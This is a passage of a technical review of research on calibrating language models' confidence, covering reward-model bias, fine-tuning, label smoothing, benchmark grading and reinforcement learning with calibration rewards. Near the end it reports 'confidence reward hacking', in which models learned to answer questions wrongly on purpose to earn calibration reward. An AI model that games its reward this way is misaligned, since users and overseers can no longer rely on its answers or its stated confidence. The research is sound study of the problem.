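Preference collapse concerns the probabilities of answers, whereas Leng and colleagues studied the confidence a model states in words. They suspected that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. To test this, they added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. When two copies of a response differed only in that number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with 7 to 10 above the copy with 0 to 3, even for responses that people had rejected.

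If this bias is strong enough, reinforcement learning should make a model more likely to state high confidence, whether or not its answer is right. Leng and colleagues tested this prediction using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and also tested two remedies.

PPO-M retrains the reward model so that it scores a preferred response higher with a high number and a rejected response higher with a low one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

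r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the reward for the response without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the ECEs for Llama 3 8B when it answers without reasoning first. In the column headed "PPO with requests", a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence, but the reward model was the original, biased one.

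| Questions | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object Counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

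Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for this model calibration error fell on four of the six datasets, and on five of the six when the model reasoned first. The error seems to have fallen because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, while average stated confidence rose only from about 0.93 to 0.94 (assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level).

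The column with confidence requests is better evidence for the diagnosis. Ordinary PPO used prompts that didn't ask for a confidence, so the bias had little chance to affect training. When the prompts did ask for one, the error was higher than with ordinary PPO on five of the six sets. The stated confidences also became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six sets.

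Both remedies lowered the error on every set in the table. Ranking remained poor, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, so the remedies mostly lowered the stated confidences and did much less to tie them to correctness. Neither reward is a proper scoring rule for confidence. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model does best by stating 1 when the expected reward is above average and 0 when it is below, and it never gains by stating an intermediate value such as 0.6.

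The same idea works for DPO, at least in part. Leng and colleagues added the confidence comparisons to DPO's loss on Mistral 7B, and the ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data lowered it to 0.116. On SciQ, the comparisons raised the ECE to 0.097, from 0.015 with the additional data alone.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The argument that log-loss training produces calibration still applies to supervised fine-tuning, but only for text like the fine-tuning data. On questions unlike that data, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning clearly harmed one model's calibration, while Nakkiran and colleagues found little harm in another model.

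One explanation is that fine-tuning data are narrow. If they contain nothing like an exam question, the loss doesn't correct errors that fine-tuning introduces on such questions. Huang and colleagues support this with a theorem by Oh and colleagues (2024), which gives an upper bound on calibration error under a new distribution. The bound rises when the features a network extracts from its input overlap more, and earlier research found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. But a higher bound doesn't imply a higher error. The theorem also assumes that each feature contributes separately to the prediction and that every pair of features has a joint normal distribution. It therefore explains how fine-tuning could harm calibration but doesn't predict by how much.

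Overfitting is a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning sets are small, and developers often train on them several times. Once a model has memorised an example, further training lowers the loss by pushing the probability of the example's answer towards 1, even if the model would often get similar questions wrong. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more with each pass.

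A third possibility is that the data contain facts the base model never learned, so fine-tuning trains it to give confident answers without knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They asked it questions about people, places and works, using ten different prompts per question, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

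The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best score on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A linear fit describes the pattern well:

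accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

with accuracy in percent. In the extreme case, where every training fact was unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the base model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

These measurements of accuracy don't show how confident the model was in its new errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two later studies that come closer to showing this. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that on unfamiliar questions, a fine-tuned model imitates the responses to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

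Unknown facts and overfitting are probably compatible explanations. After seeing an unknown birthday once, a model still minimises its expected log-loss on the next one by spreading its probability over the possible dates. Memorising particular dates takes repetition, and most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment also came with repetition. This suggests stopping early, or removing unknown facts if training has to continue.

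### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the loss itself. Ordinary log-loss asks the model to give the token that occurred a probability of 1. Smoothing keeps a share 1 − ε of that target and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary. If a token has a true probability q, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives it

(1 − ε) × q + ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, label smoothing trains the model to assign 0.90 to a token that is certain and 0.63 to a token with q = 0.70. The smoothed loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Smoothing adds underconfidence to offset the overconfidence that fine-tuning would otherwise produce.

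Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with and without smoothing. Smoothing lowered calibration error on MMLU and hardly affected accuracy. Among Llama 3 models, the benefit was clear with 8 billion parameters but much smaller with 3 billion or 1 billion. The researchers attribute this difference to the combination of a small network and a large vocabulary, which limits how sharply a model can concentrate its probability and so leaves less overconfidence to correct.

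The built-in underconfidence can't fully explain the benefit on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.90 and every other token one in a million. Rescaling the probabilities of the four option letters to add up to 1 brings "A" back above 0.9999. Huang and colleagues suggest that smoothing also helps keep features diverse, which would improve calibration indirectly.

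Xiao and colleagues had less success when they applied smoothing after preference tuning. On questions from the training sources, it lowered the error by about 0.02 or less in three of their four models. The model is overconfident by then, so smoothing has to reverse the overconfidence rather than just limit it.

### Using the base model's confidence

Temperature scaling normally requires questions with known answers, because the experimenter chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log-loss, a proper score, on those questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose it without known answers by using the base model's probabilities as the target, since base models are usually well calibrated.

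Matching the two models on every question makes the tuned model underconfident. Suppose there are two options, the tuned model chooses A, and the base model gives A only 0.30. Any finite temperature leaves the tuned model's probability for A above 0.50, so the closest match for this question is an infinite temperature, which gives exactly 0.50. Such questions push the overall temperature up. The base model's 0.30 also reflects its own knowledge, while the tuned model may have a good reason for choosing A. (The paper states the infinite-temperature result for any number of options, but with more than two it needs an extra condition. If the tuned model's first choice is only just ahead of the base model's, a finite temperature can fit better.)

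Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, this cut the average ECE over MMLU's 57 subjects from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses the correct answers, reached 0.098. It may have done slightly worse because each subject's temperature was fitted separately on limited data.

The guide can be the base version of a different model. GPT-4o's calibration error on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 0.212 to 0.070 when the base version of Gemma 3 12B was the guide. This is useful for commercial models whose base versions are private, provided their developers give access to token probabilities.

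When the base and tuned models give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, but the method doesn't account for this. Suppose the base model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.60, and the tuned model gives the same answer on three quarters of them. The base model might be right on 70% of those questions and 30% of the rest. The method sets the temperature using only the questions where the models agree, so its target of 0.60 would be too low. It doesn't check the tuned model's confidence at all on the questions where they disagree.

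## Right-or-wrong grading, confidence targets and scored confidence

Developers can correct a model's probabilities after training has distorted them by changing the temperature or by fine-tuning the model again. They can also change what training and testing reward. Reasoning models mostly learn from answers that a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and most benchmarks score answers the same way.

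### What each scoring rule makes worthwhile

Suppose a model's best answer is right with probability q. If a right answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, answering scores q on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess whenever q is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. The result also covers models that can search the web, because when a search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

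Now subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is above t, so a model that is less than t sure should abstain.

A different approach asks for a confidence c along with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared distance between c and that mark. The expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (c − q)², so the expected reward is

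q − q(1 − q) − (c − q)² = q² − (c − q)²

The model maximizes its expected score by stating c = q, which gives q². Since q² rises with q, the answer most likely to be right still has the highest expected score.

| Probability that the answer is right | Right-or-wrong marking | Errors cost 3 points (t = 0.75) | Scored confidence, with c = q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0.00001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
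| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

If an abstention counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it earns nothing, so scored confidence doesn't make abstaining worthwhile. The model can still name a date for a birthday it has never seen, but it should attach a confidence of 0.3%, which helps only readers who look at the number.

### Ten benchmarks

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine of them grade answers, or parts of answers, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or fails.

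The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. But its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score lower than an invented answer.

The journal version, published in 2026, keeps the same ten benchmarks and the same count, although one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. It also mentions a newer measure, the "net score", citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The net score gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still wrote that most benchmarks score abstentions zero, the same as errors, but they relied on the 2025 survey rather than a new count.

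The nine-out-of-ten figure describes prominent leaderboards better than it describes testing in general. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of evaluations, and Kalai and colleagues note that some of them accept "I don't know" as an answer. In one of these, a test of social bias, the right answer is often that the text doesn't say who committed a crime.

### Confidence targets

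Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to existing benchmarks and stating them in the prompt. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some human exams have long used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

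The first version of the paper suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The second penalty should be 3, since the formula gives 3 for t = 0.75 and a penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds. The journal version by Kalai and colleagues uses 1, 3 and 9. It calls questions that state their marking scheme "open rubric" and adds an equivalent scheme in which abstaining earns t points and errors earn nothing.

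When the prompt states the penalty for errors, one model can do well whether the penalty is small or large, by answering more readily when it is small. A model that isn't told the penalty has to compromise between bold and cautious answering.

### Behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below. (The 2025 text mistakenly reverses the condition for abstaining.) This definition doesn't require the model to state a probability, or anyone to add up the probabilities of all the ways to word an answer.

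An auditor can put the same questions to a model at several thresholds and compare its accuracy and error rates. Suppose it answers 600 of 1,000 questions at t = 0.5, with 480 right, and 400 of the same 600 at t = 0.75, with 360 right. Of the 200 answers it withheld at the higher threshold, 120 were right, or 60%, which is between 50% and 75%, as it should be. If 180 of them (90%) had been right, the model would have been too cautious.

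A model can state accurate probabilities without being behaviourally calibrated. It might correctly put its confidence at 40% and still answer when the prompt sets a threshold of 75%. A model may also abstain at the right point but state badly wrong percentages when asked for its confidence.

As with ECE, a model can do well on the audit without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model with this problem that is right 60% of the time passes if it answers everything at t = 0.5 and nothing at t = 0.75. The problem does show up in the score, because this model earns nothing at t = 0.75, where a model that could pick out its reliable answers would earn something.

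### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without a marking scheme in the prompt and then with one. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

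The first two columns of figures below come from prompts without a marking scheme. The error rates are calculated as accuracy minus the published score, which deducts one point per error. The last two columns give that score without the remedy.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the remedy | Errors, without and with the remedy | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
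| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt included the penalty, and they abstained more as the threshold rose. But they didn't abstain nearly enough to be behaviourally calibrated. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the remedy, so it would have done better by not answering at all.

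The remedy lowers accuracy when the prompt doesn't include the grading scheme, so a developer who cares about reported accuracy has a reason to reject it. When the prompts included the scheme, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. The comparison at a penalty of zero is less direct than the others because the model couldn't abstain and had to choose the better of its two answers.

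However, users rarely state a threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that prompts without a marking scheme are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to follow thresholds perfectly in tests and still guess in normal conversation, where it has to infer how serious an error would be.

### What withheld answers cost

Abstaining also removes right answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about a third of the withheld answers were right. Withholding them improves the score only if the threshold is above roughly 34%. For GPT-5, the threshold must be above about 19%.

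Two smaller OpenAI models provide a more extreme case. On SimpleQA without a marking scheme, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it had the higher accuracy despite making many more errors. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

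Telling GPT-5-mini to guess instead of withholding answers added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. Few readers would want such answers stated as fact. Someone who can check an answer in seconds may still prefer one with a 9% chance of being right to none, but someone asking for the load limit of a lift would not. No single confidence threshold suits both people, which is a good reason to let the prompt set it.

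### Does grading drive training?

The incentive to guess follows mathematically from right-or-wrong marking, but the evidence that it explains the behaviour of released models is much weaker. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. In the journal version, they argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they do not measure it in either version, for example by comparing developers who select models by different scores.

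GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strong claim that benchmark accuracy determines every decision developers make. OpenAI released the model even though it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. Other causes of overconfidence, such as reward models that give confident wording higher scores, would remain even if every leaderboard changed its grading.

The case is stronger for reasoning models, because they are often trained with right-or-wrong marks as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The incentive reaches the model directly, without a leaderboard, and experimenters can change the reward and observe the effect.

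### Training with scored confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence. The reward is the correctness mark minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that mark.

One set of models trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The experimenters removed one, both or neither of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were hard to answer from the text. Another set of models trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The experimenters then tested each model on the kind of questions it had trained on and on question sets it hadn't trained on, such as trivia and science.

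For comparison, the experimenters asked the base model and an ordinary RLVR model to state their confidence. They also trained separate classifiers, the same size as the original model, to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. In the table, the first column of figures gives accuracy on HotpotQA and the rest give ECEs.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA | Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics | Five other sets, after mathematics training |
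|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLVR with log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| RLVR with squared-error classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Compared with RLVR, RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The two methods also had nearly equal accuracy on mathematics, at 72.7% and 72.9%.

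The RLVR model's error of 0.37 on HotpotQA equals its share of wrong answers, as we would expect if its stated confidence were always near 100%. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in the table this holds only for datasets the model wasn't trained on. On HotpotQA and mathematics, the base model's stated confidence was even worse than the RLVR model's, because the base model was wrong more often.

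RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. Stating its overall success rate of 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24, so the model had learned that rate very well but had learned only moderately well which questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Its AUROC of 0.69 fits this.

The reward lowers error more than the written analysis does. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and used 113 tokens per response instead of 249. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

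The stated confidences can also improve accuracy. When the experimenters sampled several responses and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than under a plain majority vote.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Squared error and log-loss are both proper scoring rules, but they behave differently when a developer adds them to a correctness reward. A model can always get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, so the correctness reward has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of doing this.

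With log-loss as the added term, the best expected reward for an honest answer is

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 this expected reward is −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. An honest answer earns more only when q is above about 0.65. Doubling the squared-error penalty has a similar effect, since the expected reward becomes q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 0.5.

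Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. A model that states confidence c receives a reward of f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. The expected reward must be highest when c is honest, and that maximum must rise with the chance of being right. They report that when the reward allowed it, models learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose in practical datasets.

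Their paper also connects scored confidence to confidence targets. Imagine that an examiner will draw the threshold t only after the model has stated its confidence c, and will count the answer if t is below c and an abstention otherwise. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the average scores are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Tan and colleagues prove that any positive, continuous weight with a finite first integral gives a reward that can't be hacked. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is the RLCR reward. Damani and colleagues' method is therefore equivalent to an exam with a hidden random penalty, in which thresholds above 0.5 get a quarter of the total weight. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as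 c approaches 1.

The choice of weight matters in practice because a trained model never reaches the ideal. Some sound rewards penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others do the opposite. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less. A developer who would accept underconfidence in a medical assistant, for example, might choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

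### When the model rarely states a doubt

Even with a sound reward, a model can learn very little about what confidence to state if it always states the same one. RLCR uses GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO learns only from the confidence values the model samples. If every response in a group states 95%, comparing them favours right answers over wrong ones but can't show whether 60% would have earned a higher reward.

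*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidences on programming problems clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after RLCR training. The paper attributes this to sampling the confidence as text, which means training can adjust it only through a single reward for the whole response. Its alternative, CREDO, takes the confidence from a differentiable readout, so the gradient of the calibration loss can act on it directly. On mathematics and code, the paper reports better accuracy and calibration for CREDO than for the methods it was compared with.

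Other papers keep the model's stated confidence but change what it covers. *RL-ARC* (2026) scores the model's confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the reward to several candidate answers, which suits questions where a single answer and percentage would leave out most of what the model could report.

### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

RLCR's calibration carried over only partly to other tasks. After training on HotpotQA, its calibration error on six other datasets was 0.21, about half the base model's 0.40 but seven times its error on HotpotQA. The separate log-loss classifier reached 0.24, so RLCR's advantage over this simpler approach was small. After training on mathematics, RLCR's error on other tasks was 0.25.

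Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences in its different answers to the same question were consistent. If only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to at most 100%. Their sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

A warm-up stage before reinforcement learning on mathematics improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks but lowered accuracy. The experimenters fine-tuned one model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Its calibration error on other tasks fell to 0.18, and its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how well calibration would transfer in a much larger model trained on many tasks at once.

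This limited transfer is a reason to measure calibration wherever people use a model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, that leaderboards should add a column for it, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw in method. One of their reasons is that in automated systems, one component's confident mistake becomes the next one's input. The proposal is harder to apply to open-ended writing because researchers have not yet agreed how to define confidence and correctness there.

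They consider their proposal compatible with penalties for errors. Adding a column for calibration does little on its own to discourage guessing if developers still compete on accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error next to accuracy, its main measure, and most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it.
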